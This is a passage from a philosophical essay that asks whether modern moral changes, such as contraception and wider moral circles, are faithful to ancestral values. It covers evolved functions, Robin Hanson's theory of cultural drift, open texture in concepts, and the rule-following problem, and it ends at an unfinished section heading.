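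Anscombe identified a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much. A couple who use a calendar and a thermometer to be sure of avoiding conception have also arranged for their intercourse to be infertile. Most members of the commission that advised Paul VI had thought that a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but that each act didn't have to be. Aquinas's answer about walking on one's hands also depends on the harm done, and a couple who have raised two children and don't want a third pose little threat to the survival of the species.

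The most general objection is that a purpose doesn't by itself oblige anyone to serve it, just as the daughter born to take over the farm wasn't obliged to farm. A believer can answer that God, who is wise and good, gave sex its purpose and may have authority over how people use it. Some natural-law philosophers hold instead that certain ends, such as having children, are part of a good human life, which would give people a reason to respect those ends for their own sake.

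A drive's selected function is only a fact about which of its effects helped our ancestors leave descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who rely on such functions may all agree that no "ought" follows from them without a further premise. Sexual jealousy, for example, may have spread because it led men to frighten off rivals, but a man deserves no credit for fulfilling that function when he frightens off his wife's friends.

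Millikan accepts that if an exact copy of you came into existence by accident, its heart would have no function under her definition, because it would have the wrong history. If the copy loved your children just as you do, its love would have no function either. But the love would be just as valuable to the children, so its value can't come from its function.

If we set authority aside and ask only whether the drives still do what they were for, the answer for contraception is mixed. Sexual desire surely spread partly because it led to conception, and contraception stops it from doing so. But people also have sex on many days when conception is impossible, and some biologists think this helped keep couples together while they raised children. If so, sex with contraception still performs one of its functions. Parental tenderness may be working better than ever, since almost all children in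 rich countries now survive. We can use this standard to judge each drive separately, but not to combine those judgments into an overall judgment of the couple.

### Strangers, animals and nations

Whether wider moral circles are faithful to what compassion evolved for depends mostly on how we describe that function. Charities don't need to settle this, because they can appeal to compassion's actual domain, which is whatever triggers it now. A photograph of one child with large eyes will trigger tenderness whether or not compassion evolved to respond to distant children. Factory farms rarely trigger it, because few customers ever see or hear the animals. If the proper domain of compassion includes animals, our lack of feeling for them is a false negative, like a bird's failure to notice a wasp that looks like a twig.

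Loyalty to nations fits its evolved function better than one might expect. Sperber and Hirschfeld argue that the proper domain of the mechanism for recognising social groups, meaning what it evolved to respond to, is whatever groups a society really has. If people treat a caste or a nation as a group, and membership has real consequences, then it is a real group and falls within that domain. But they also say that ideas of kin solidarity can strengthen coalitions of people who aren't kin, which they treat as a kind of supernormal stimulus. A soldier who regards his compatriots as members of his group is correct, but if he feels for them as he does for his brothers, that feeling is outside its proper domain.

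## Judging by whether a culture will survive

A soldier who dies childless for his country does badly by the standard of reproductive success. But if enough people are willing to take that risk, the country may survive a war that would otherwise have destroyed it, and pass its language, laws and customs on to other people's children. This suggests judging a change in values by its effect on the culture instead of on the number of descendants. The change is sound if it helps the culture that adopts it persist and spread, and otherwise it is drift. The source value is again a selection pressure, but this one acted on whole communities, because those with harmful norms tended to die out.

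Robin Hanson, the main defender of this standard, was also tempted to identify with natural selection when he asked which of his origins to embrace. *My Culture Posts*, his list of his writing on the subject, goes back to 2018 and has more than 40 entries for 2024.

In a 2024 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson divides changes by their cause. Some follow a programme that selection favoured long ago, as when people behave differently in a crowd. Others happen because one culture does better than another. He calls the rest drift. The survival standard, however, concerns a change's effects, and a random change can still help a culture by luck. Hanson accepts that we can't tell much about any single change, but he guesses that a thousand of them, with nothing to weed out the bad ones, will do harm overall, much as a thousand random edits would harm a working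 computer program.

### Four conditions for cultures to adapt

Hanson explains the mechanism most fully in Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. People can vary some habits on their own, such as how they cook, but other norms bind a whole community, such as who may marry or what counts as a crime. Selling a kidney, for example, is legal only in Iran, so someone elsewhere who thinks it a good idea can't simply try it. Hanson compares community-wide norms to the features that all members of a species must share to breed with one another. Selection can improve these norms only if different communities follow different ones and some communities do better than others.

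Selection among cultures keeps them well adapted only if there are enough different cultures, the badly adapted ones lose out, the circumstances they must adapt to don't change too fast, and the cultures themselves don't change too fast. Hanson compares the process to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for the speed and the bends. He thinks all four conditions have got worse since 1700.

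| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | Perhaps one to ten |
| Selection between cultures | War, famine and disease often ended a culture | Cultures rarely die, and birth rates select slowly |
| Change in the environment | World economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles in under 20 years |
| Change within cultures | People tried to keep to custom | Activists and youth movements seek change |

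A simple model shows how these conditions combine. It comes from the study of genetic adaptation to changing environments and isn't Hanson's own. Suppose a norm can take a range of values, such as the usual age of marriage, and that the best value moves by *m* each generation. If the average culture is a distance *d* behind the best value, selection moves the average towards it by *s* × *V* × *d*, where *V* is the variance among cultures and *s* is the strength of selection. The gap stops growing when this equals *m*, so it settles at

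*d* = *m* / (*sV*)

If *m* becomes 50 times larger, as Hanson's figures for economic growth suggest, and variety and selection each fall to a tenth of their former levels, the gap becomes 5,000 times larger. Nobody has measured these quantities for real cultures, but the formula shows why Hanson worries about these changes happening together. The model fits change within cultures less well. If each culture changes at random in its own direction, the changes add to *V* and give selection more differences to act on. Changes do more harm when they move every culture in the same direction at once, which is more likely when there are few independent cultures.

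According to Hanson, cultural variety fell when governments forced peasant communities into nations with one language, one system of measures and one market. In France this happened largely in the late nineteenth century. Over the last century, the world's elites have also become more alike. People still differ in their food, clothes and holidays, but Hanson considers this variety shallow because it hardly affects which groups grow or shrink, as being a Harry Potter fan would if all fans became celibate.

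Selection weakened because societies became rich, healthy and mostly peaceful. A village in 1700 with a harmful marriage custom might not survive the next famine, but a rich country can keep a harmful custom for generations. From about 1900, artists and intellectuals began to seek cultural change deliberately. Secondary schools brought teenagers together, and youth movements became a major source of new values. According to Hanson's surveys, the young win at least three quarters of their conflicts with the old. He sees no reason to expect their causes to help a society last. He allows that evolution might have given people some hidden knack for choosing the right activists, but he can't think what it would be.

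### Low fertility as a symptom

Hanson came to the subject through falling birth rates. He found about half a dozen cultural trends behind them, including later parenthood and the belief that each child needs a great deal of attention, and wondered why they all lowered fertility. He concluded that they were symptoms of a failure in cultural evolution. In a poorer and more divided world, neighbours with more children would have displaced a culture with such norms before the norms spread far.

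However, the trends all favour smaller families, and if norms were changing at random, we would expect some to favour larger ones. Six fair coins all land the same way up only about once in 32 tries, so six trends in one direction suggest a common cause, such as wealth, schooling or the fall in child deaths. As a partial answer, Hanson has suggested that when selection no longer constrains a culture, its members may move back towards what comes naturally to people, including some of the ways of foragers. If so, rich people's values would count as drift partly because they have moved closer to those of the ancestral environment.

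### Copying abstract values

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson describes another source of unplanned change. People inherit some of their culture as specific practices and some as abstract goals that they have to work out how to meet. Specific practices go out of date when conditions change quickly, so modern cultures rely more on abstract goals. But learners can't observe a goal directly and have to infer it from what other people do, and two people may infer slightly different goals from the same behaviour. Hanson concludes that people copy abstract values less accurately than specific practices.

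Loyalty is a good example. A young hunter in a foraging band might learn to bring his meat back to camp and share it with everyone, and the others would soon tell him if he got it wrong. A child in a modern state learns to love her country by watching adults pay taxes, stand for the anthem and mourn dead soldiers. She might conclude that she owes loyalty to the government, to the constitution, to people who speak her language or to everyone inside the borders. All of these fit what she has seen, but they would lead her to act differently in a civil war or when refugees arrived. Loyalty to humanity is even more abstract, and there are fewer rituals to learn it from. One person may take it to mean helping the poorest people alive, and another, protecting people who haven't been born yet.

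Hanson notes that such errors may cancel out when people learn from many independent examples. If each example misleads a learner by a typical amount σ, averaging *n* of them reduces her typical error to σ/√*n*, which is a fifth of σ for 25 examples. But people often learn their values from the same films, songs and famous events. If half of the variance in each example's error comes from one film that everybody has seen, averaging can't remove that half. The typical error with 25 examples is then √(0.5 + 0.5/25)σ, or about 0.72σ, and a whole generation errs in much the same direction.

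Hanson offers no measurements of copying error, and abstraction probably sometimes makes copying more reliable. For example, a cook who knows how a dish should taste can correct a misprint in the recipe that a cook who knows only the steps would pass on. Hanson accepts that drift might have been worse if people had kept to specific practices in a fast-changing world.

### Whether cultures can improve without dying

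Critics doubt that shared norms improve only when whole cultures fail. People also choose among competing ideas within a culture, and an idea can gain or lose acceptance in a few years. For example, the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, after people had seen the results.

Hanson agrees that selection within cultures works very well for technology and business, where one firm can try something without the others. He worries instead about shared values, as he explains in his September 2026 post *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. The ban on alcohol did harm that people could see fairly quickly. But a norm that lowers birth rates may suit nearly everyone who follows it and do its damage a century later, so complaints are unlikely to correct it in time.

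Societies can also copy successful neighbours. Many countries adopted factories, parliaments and mass schooling after seeing how powerful Britain and the United States had become. Hanson thinks such copying has probably produced most of the adaptive change of the modern era, but that it has also used up the variety it depends on. Once everyone has copied the same leaders, few different societies are left to learn from. Countries also tend to copy whatever seems to make a society rich or admired now, which may not be what makes it last.

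Ivan objected that cultures don't have clear edges, since the finance departments of two companies may have more in common with each other than with their own engineers. Hanson replied that each behaviour has its own scale, and that he worries about those the whole world now shares. This seems fair, but his evidence that selection between groups matters so much is mostly analogy. He cites research suggesting that most life today descends from species in small, fragmented habitats such as reefs and rainforests, and that industries with many small firms innovate more. When Ivan asked how large the first effect was, Hanson could say only that it was substantial. Nations also differ from firms, which often close and leave their customers to better competitors.

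### If the Amish inherit the earth

Hanson expects the present world civilisation to decline roughly as Rome did. Population would fall first, followed by the economy, innovation and eventually liberal values, and groups with many children would take over. He says the early Christians doubled in number about every 20 years for three centuries. The Amish, a Protestant community that limits its use of modern technology, have grown at that rate for over a century and now number about 400,000. If they keep doubling at that rate, they will number about 410 million in 200 years and match today's world population in a little under 290. However, few groups have stayed the same while growing a thousandfold.

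Ivan doubted that such groups would replace everyone else. He pointed out that in Israel, many people leave the most religious communities for more moderate ones, and others leave the moderate ones for secular life. A secular culture could therefore last a long time by drawing in people from larger families. European cities similarly relied on newcomers to survive for centuries, although more people died in them than were born there. Hanson answered that this works only while the surrounding civilisation is big and attractive enough to draw people in. After the fall of Rome, people who left a strict religious group had no such civilisation to join.

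In his follow-up essay to the interview, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan calls the predicted fall in innovation the weakest part of the argument. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson uses, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and other institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing but doubts it will arrive in time, a view Ivan finds quite pessimistic.

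### Survival and goodness

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks from whose point of view cultural drift would be a problem, even if he is right. It argues that if the Amish replace a culture that couldn't sustain itself, selection has worked as expected. What Hanson fears losing, such as liberal politics, is what his own culture values. Hanson replied that this was his point. He said that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement, and that he looks at our culture from outside to show people that it is in danger.

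This is a sensible answer, but it gives survival a much smaller role. Hanson told Ivan that people should pick the few things they most care about and combine them with whatever helps a culture last. A value then needs a lasting culture to have a future, but lasting doesn't make the value good. Somebody still has to decide what is worth preserving, and Hanson picks open intellectual inquiry because he already values it, so he is again judging by present values.

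Hanson sometimes goes further. He has named adaptiveness as his usual standard for judging moral claims, and in October 2026 he published a post called *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*. If survival is the measure of good values, cruel practices that last become hard to criticise. Many Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet, and the custom lasted for most of a thousand years. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing. When Māori invaders arrived in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to keep their law, and the invaders killed many of them and enslaved the rest. Judged by survival, the law was a mistake and the invaders' readiness to kill was sound. But one can think the Moriori should have fought without thinking the invaders had better values.

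One remedy Hanson discusses raises the same problem. He suggests that for-profit orphanages would raise a great many children if the law let them sell the children at 18. He prefers a different remedy and knows that most people hate this one, but he thinks it belongs on the list. If survival were the only standard, the fact that this is slavery would count against it only if slavery made the culture less likely to last.

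Hanson doesn't want to bring back the old kind of selection either. In *Directed Culture Trials*, also from October 2026, he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. But by his own account, mass death used to keep cultures well adapted, so he must value something besides adaptation if he prefers a gentler method.

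It is also unclear what has to survive. Hanson treats the rise of Christianity as the replacement of Roman culture, but Christian Romans still spoke Latin and kept much of Roman law. If a liberal society gave up open debate and women's careers to raise its birth rate, its citizens might lose most of what they had hoped to save, even if their country survived. To say whether a culture had survived, we would need a rule for how much it can change and still be the same culture.

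### Converts and children

People can join a culture as well as be born into it, so a culture can do well by this standard even if its members have few children. Suppose that couples in a secular city average 1.4 surviving children, which makes each generation 70% as large as the last. If 30 newcomers adopt the city's values for every 100 adults in the previous generation, the number of people who hold those values will stay the same. Conversion probably also explains much of the growth of early Christianity. The sociologist Rodney Stark, whose estimate of how fast it grew is close to Hanson's, thought that people usually joined through friends and relatives who already belonged. But a culture can't be sure of attracting enough converts. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none now.

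Whether contraception counts as drift therefore depends on how many outsiders a culture can recruit. Recruiting is becoming harder for every culture, because most people now live in countries with fertility below replacement.

Wider moral circles may help a culture recruit members, because strangers are more likely to join people who treat them well. Hanson thinks liberal values spread largely because the most successful societies held them and others feared falling behind, so he expects those values to become less common if the success ends. By the survival standard, the same kindness to outsiders could count as sound in 1950 and as drift in 2150, even if it helped the outsiders just as much.

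Whether national loyalty carried over well depends on which culture's survival we are judging by. French patriotism helped France survive the First World War, but the schools that taught it also punished children for speaking Breton. Breton soldiers who died at Verdun in 1916 may have helped save a nation that was replacing their language with French.

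## Why the old use of a moral concept leaves new cases open

The schools that taught Breton children French also taught them to say "we" about the whole French nation. Their great-grandparents had probably said it mostly about people from their own parish. Whether the children were using the old idea correctly is a separate question from whether this wider use helped them leave descendants or helped a culture survive. Here the source value is a concept, and an extension is faithful if the concept's meaning covers the new case.

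This standard is attractive partly because people can often agree about what a word means even when they disagree about values. For example, an atheist can tell whether a believer has broken a fast. If the meaning of "one of us" settled whether it covers a stranger in Marseille, we could judge the Breton children without relying on our own views about nations. But people use a word only for the cases they meet, and it is not obvious that those uses settle how it applies to new cases.

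### Cats, gold and mothers

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann raised this difficulty in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Suppose you say there is a cat next door, then go and find one that you can stroke and hear purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or died and came back to life, you might call it a cat with extraordinary powers, or you might decide that it belonged to a new species. The way people have always used the word "cat" doesn't settle which is right, because nobody has ever had to decide.

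Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define it more exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the world settle whether it applies. Even if we knew everything about the giant animal's organs and ancestry, we would still have to decide what to call it.

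Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people apply them inconsistently to ordinary things. We can remove much of this vagueness by agreeing on a rule, for example that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Waismann thought that no rule could remove open texture, because we can't guard against a doubt that hasn't occurred to us. Chemists might define gold by the lines in its spectrum, then discover a substance that passes every test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), he thought the problem arises because we can never describe a thing completely. We can always add another detail, and our definitions can't allow for every detail that might matter.

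Waismann developed the idea from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts he had read. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture*, prefers Wittgenstein's version and argues that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. That distinction is important for ancestral values because, if we can't tell whether a forager's word for kindness covered animals, we may lack evidence of what the word meant, or its meaning may never have settled the question.

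The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of open texture is the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the baby, and she usually raised it too. Reproductive medicine can now divide these roles among three women. Suppose people have an old norm of looking after their elderly mothers. A man with three such women in his life can't find out which of them the norm applies to by studying how his ancestors used the word. Shapiro and Roberts point out that many cases of open texture arise like this, when something that speakers had always taken for granted stops being true. People can then add to the old meaning by agreeing on an answer, using the word in more than one sense, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

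### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His best-known example, from 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car is less clear. These cases are more ordinary than Waismann's, since a council could easily have thought of roller skates and listed them.

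In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why lawmakers can't avoid leaving some cases open. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also partly indefinite. A council that bans cars from a park wants peace and quiet, and is willing to keep drivers out to get it. But it may never have considered whether to give up some of that quiet for children who enjoy electric toy cars. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the child's pleasure. Hart thought this decision makes the original aim more definite.

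The aim behind an ancestral norm may also have been indefinite. If the members of a band shared meat with anyone who came to their fire, they may not have settled whether they did so to feed the hungry or to keep the peace, just as the council had no definite aim about toy cars.

Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, argued that we should interpret a rule by its purpose. He imagined patriots who want to mount a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would make no noise and run nobody over. Purpose helps here because the reasons for the ban on vehicles are fairly obvious, but it helps less with compassion, because several descriptions of compassion's purpose fit how the concept was used in the past.

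### The Druids and the aeroplane

Asking what the original speakers would have said may not settle such cases, because their answer can depend on how they first come across the new thing. The philosopher Mark Wilson gave an example in his 1982 paper "Predicate Meets Property". He imagined an isolated community of Druids who have never seen an aeroplane. In one version, a plane flies over, the Druids call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. In another, the plane crashes in the jungle unnoticed, and the Druids find it on the ground later. They take it for a kind of house, and it never occurs to them that aeroplanes might be birds.

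In both versions, the Druids think they are using "bird" as they always have. Their use of the word before they meet the plane is also the same in both, so it can't make one classification correct and the other a mistake. Our own word excludes planes because it depends on anatomy and descent, but the Druids may have cared only about what flies.

A band's first meeting with foreigners could have the same effect. If the first foreigners are a family fleeing a drought, the band may see them as people like themselves who have lost their camp, but if they are raiders, the band may group foreigners with dangerous animals like leopards. Each generation would then teach its children that "one of us" had always included foreigners, or had always excluded them. So even if we could ask our ancestors about a modern case, their answer might depend on how we introduced it.

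### Who counts as "one of us"

Suppose that a small band uses a phrase like "one of us" for those whose welfare matters. Nearly everyone it covers is a relative, lives nearby, returns favours and can suffer. Four children who grow up in the band might each associate the phrase with a different one of these features. They would still agree about typical members, and might never notice any difference. Modern life separates the features:

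| | Kin | Lives nearby | Returns favours | Can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the band | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreigner on another continent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pig on a farm down the road | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Descendant born in 500 years | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fellow citizen never met | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the four modern cases, a rule based on kinship covers only the descendant, a rule based on living nearby covers only the pig, and a rule based on favours covers only the fellow citizen, who pays taxes into the same fund as everyone else. A rule based on suffering covers all four.

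Some of the entries are debatable. The foreigner may have sewn your shirt, and trade is arguably a way of returning favours. A descendant five centuries from now is about 20 generations away and would inherit, through a single line of descent, an average of (1/2)²⁰ of your genes, or about one part in a million. It isn't obvious that this descendant is your kin in any sense that would have mattered to a forager.

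A more serious objection is that real bands included untypical members. A baby returned no favours, a sister who had married into another band lived far away, and a brother's wife might not be kin. If the band counted all three as "one of us", it can't have been following a rule based on favours alone, nearness alone or kinship alone. All three would fit a rule based on suffering, but they would also fit a rule that requires at least three of the four features, and none of the modern cases meets that requirement.

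Many more rules are also possible. Suppose a rule must include anyone with all four features, exclude anything with none, and never count an extra feature against anyone. There are 166 such rules, and the cases of the baby, the sister and the brother's wife eliminate only 44 of them.

Further cases would eliminate more rules, but they can also bring in new features. If the band found a wounded raider and left him to die, it might be because he was dangerous. The table has no column for danger, so his row would be the same as the foreigner's. We might then conclude that the foreigner isn't "one of us" either, even though he poses no danger.

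### Two people who learn the same word

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the same problem with the word "happiness". Scandinavian countries come top when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when surveys ask how meaningful people's lives are. Happiness is still real, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain.

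Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happiness" from easy cases like these. She can't learn from them whether it means satisfaction with one's life or frequent good feelings, but she will still have an opinion when she compares Finland with Costa Rica. In his illustration, one learner gives Finland a 5 and Costa Rica a 4, while another gives Costa Rica a 5 and Finland a 4.5. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree about so many other questions that they never discover they have learned slightly different concepts.

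Alexander thinks moral theories behave the same way, and compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take on that stretch. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. People who base morality on God, on rules or on total happiness all agree that it is wrong to steal from the poor, but they would disagree badly if they had the power to redesign the world. Alexander says his intuitions tell him to follow every line at once, so he finds each destination repugnant.

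The railway image may make our ancestors' concepts seem too definite, because the track beyond West Oakland already leads somewhere, even if no passenger has been there. Similarly, each of Alexander's learners has a settled way of ranking countries before anyone asks about Finland. If foragers were like this, each of them meant something definite by "one of us", though they didn't all mean the same thing. But their concept may have been more like the Druids' word, whose meaning isn't settled even for a single speaker.

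One of Alexander's readers adds that a concept may rest on a false picture of the world. The reader quotes the example of a robot that treats the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and wants to get rid of the blue ones. Since the world isn't like that, it is hard to say what the robot really wants. Similarly, a clan might count everyone descended from a particular sacred eagle as "one of us". Strictly speaking, the phrase covers nobody, because nobody is descended from an eagle. The clan's descendants would have to replace the concept even to apply it to people in their own camp.

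### Rules and the people who follow them

Wittgenstein described a more radical problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists he is going on in the same way as before.

Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that the word "plus" in your past sums really stood for a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

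*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus. You might say that you learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. You might appeal to the answers you are disposed to give, but people are disposed to make some mistakes, and they have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

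When the pupil was shown 2, 4, 8, the teacher's intention settled which rule was right. Kripke's sceptic asks what such an intention consists of. If the sceptic is right, even reading a forager's mind wouldn't tell us what she meant by "one of us", because we would find a limited number of memories, feelings and habits, and many rules would fit them all.

However, the sceptic's argument gives no special reason to worry about modern extensions, because it applies to every word and every case. It would cast as much doubt on whether "one of us" covered the next baby born in the band as on whether it covers a pig. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein replies that no private fact makes it true that you meant plus. We say you meant plus because your answers agree with those of the people around you. The members of a band agreed in calling its babies "one of us", but they had no shared practice for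 pigs in factory farms.

Shapiro and Roberts think open texture leads to a general scepticism about meaning only if we insist that a meaning must fix how a word applies in every possible situation. In their view, a word only has to be clear in the situations where people use it. Quus is also a bizarre rule that no child would naturally pick up, so a theory of how people learn might exclude it. That theory probably wouldn't exclude kinship or suffering, since a child could easily learn either.

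### Death, pregnancy and the pill

Some real technologies have made old moral concepts hard to apply. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel examine three of them in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, and the mechanical ventilator is the clearest example. For most of history, a person who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat and all consciousness, so people rarely had to ask which of these losses counted as death. From the early 1950s, ventilators could keep the heart beating in patients who showed no brain activity. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them".

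In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance on deeply unconscious patients kept alive by ventilators, and he replied that it was for doctors to define death. One American newspaper concluded that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could withdraw artificial treatment. Meanwhile, surgeons had begun to transplant kidneys and needed to know when a donor was dead. A symposium in 1966 ended without agreement on the question. Two years later, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for what is now called brain death. Doctors soon adopted them widely, though critics complained that the committee had been too concerned with the supply of organs.

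Throughout this period, people accepted the norm that surgeons may take organs only from the dead. After 1968, surgeons could follow this norm and still take organs from patients whom doctors would previously have considered alive. We can't tell whether this was faithful to the old norm by asking what people meant by "dead" in 1900, because they had never seen anyone whose heart was beating but whose brain had stopped for good. Nickel and colleagues stress that the uncertainty was both factual and moral, because calling a patient dead also meant saying how doctors could treat the body.

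The contraceptive pill is a more mixed case. Some doctors argued that prescribing it wasn't medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. Medicine had mostly meant treating the sick, and the old concept does seem to have left open whether it included helping healthy people control their fertility. Students and staff at a Californian university debated whether the campus health service should provide contraception at all. But an unmarried woman who took the pill to have sex was clearly not being chaste. The pill made people doubt whether chastity was important rather than what the word covered.

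Nickel and colleagues also discuss the home pregnancy test, which became available in the late 1970s. Women who had relied on a doctor to confirm a pregnancy could now find out privately, and they often decided what to do before they told anyone. Much of the dispute was about authority, since many doctors didn't trust women to use the test properly. The word "pregnant" still applied to the same women, who now knew sooner. The harder question was when someone becomes a parent. A woman who lost an embryo after five weeks might once have noticed only a late period, but with a test she could know she had been pregnant. It is unclear whether the old idea of losing a child applies to her.

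In all three cases, signs of people's uncertainty begin to appear up to several years after the technology does and later fade, even where public controversy continues. Nickel and colleagues suggest that people may have found new answers, or that politics may have crowded out the search for them. Either way, the fading uncertainty doesn't show that the old concept already contained the answer.

### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

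New cases can cause different kinds of trouble. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, explains a division that he developed with Guido Löhr:

- In a conceptual gap, we have no concept that fits the new case. If doctors removed a baby from an artificial womb after 40 weeks, "birth" wouldn't seem quite the right word.
- In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept seems to fit, and we are unsure which to use. People may perceive a social robot as alive although they know that it is a machine.
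- In a conceptual misalignment, an existing concept fits the new case easily, but using it conflicts with values that people would endorse if they thought about it.

Hopster warns that people may disagree about which kind of trouble they face, and brain death shows how easily this happens. Fisher complained that he had no words to describe his patients, which is a gap. A nurse who saw a warm body with no brain activity might have thought that both "alive" and "dead" applied, which is an overlap. Critics who think the Harvard criteria serve surgeons better than patients are describing a misalignment.

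A misalignment is the easiest to overlook, because the old word still applies without difficulty. People call a sow that can't turn round in her crate "livestock" as readily as they did a pig rooting in the woods. If something is wrong with using the same word for both, we would have to find it by asking what people value on reflection, which is a separate standard from the meaning of the concept.

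How much a new case disrupts a concept also depends on the culture. Hopster notes that giving legal rights to a river disturbs traditional Western ideas of a legal person far more than Māori ideas about people's relationship with their environment. The southern African philosophy of Ubuntu counts ancestors and future generations as members of the community. For someone brought up with it, the descendant in the table might not be a new case. Ancestral bands probably differed in similar ways, so a case open for one may have been settled for another.

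### Floppy and stiff concepts

Hanson thinks that open concepts help to explain cultural drift. In *Floppy vs Stiff Concepts*, he calls a concept floppy if people can change it without having to change much else. Most concepts to do with status, norms and the arts are floppy. People can change what counts as respect, for example, with only a few adjustments elsewhere. Stiff concepts change less, either because they stay close to what people can observe, like an accountant's idea of cost, or because they have tight, often mathematical connections to many other concepts. Redefining mass, for example, would mean rewriting much of physics.

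Hanson suggests we could slow cultural drift by using stiffer concepts for our norms and values, perhaps taken from economics. His model is the study of law and economics, which recommends the legal rulings that appear most efficient. He expects values would still change, but more the way computer languages do, through occasional decisions by a committee.

Even stiff concepts can turn out to be open. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that physicists changed their concepts of mass, time and space, an example Waismann had already used. Before 1905, people who used the word "simultaneous" assumed that two events either happened at the same time or didn't. Einstein showed that the answer can depend on how the observer is moving.

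We also can't tell from a concept's stiffness whether it is the right one. Hamilton's coefficient of relatedness is about as stiff as a concept of kinship could be. It is almost zero for the descendant 500 years from now, and exactly zero for an unrelated adopted daughter. If we used it to decide who counts as family, our answers would hardly drift. But most people would think we had got the adopted daughter wrong, and foragers who raised an orphan might well have agreed. To make a floppy concept stiff, we first have to choose one of the rules that fitted its past use.

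### Where past use gives no verdict

Past use does settle many cases. A father who claims that "looking after your children" allows him to eat well while his son goes hungry is misusing the phrase, whatever century he lives in. A couple who raise two children with care are looking after their children in the oldest sense of the words.

It is less clear whether the norm applies to a third child whom they decide not to conceive. Foragers sometimes abstained from sex, and some abandoned newborns, so they did face choices about how many children to raise. But they could rarely plan family size in advance while continuing to have sex. A duty to look after one's children seems to presuppose that the children exist. If so, using contraception neither follows the norm nor breaks it.

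The foreigner, the pig and the fellow citizen are harder cases because people who include them and people who leave them out can both point to something that was present when foragers used the phrase. There may be no fact about what ancestral users meant in these cases, and if there isn't, no discovery about their lives could supply one.

If that is right, then judged by past use alone, the wider moral circle is neither a faithful generalisation nor drift. Some people say that our ancestors' idea of kindness, properly understood, always included animals. Others say that generosity to foreigners distorts an idea that was only ever about one's own people. Both of these popular claims would then be mistaken, because they treat a later decision as one the original users had already made.

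Some extensions can still be better than others. A council can have good reasons to let the toy car into the park, even if the old rule didn't require it to. Some philosophers also deny that past use alone determines a word's meaning. They hold that the nature of a thing, or what people later discover about it, can make one extension correct even if the word's first users couldn't have known that it was.

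## Whether an extension of a moral concept can still be correct

People who call modern pig farming cruel usually think the word already fits, and that anyone who disagrees has missed something. They rarely think they are giving the word a new meaning. In the clearest old cases of cruelty, such as a master who whips a slave for fun, someone suffers badly, and the person responsible knows this, enjoys it and has no good reason for it. A sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in also suffers, but the farmer may take no pleasure in it, and he has a reason, since crates make pork cheaper.

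An old definition of a moral word doesn't settle whether a new use of the word is correct. The Roman philosopher Seneca defined cruelty as harshness in exacting punishment, and keeping a sow in a crate isn't punishment. If he was right, people who call the crate cruel are using the word in a different sense. But people often define a word badly even when they use it well, so Seneca's definition may not have captured what he himself meant by cruelty.

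### Deepening an old concept

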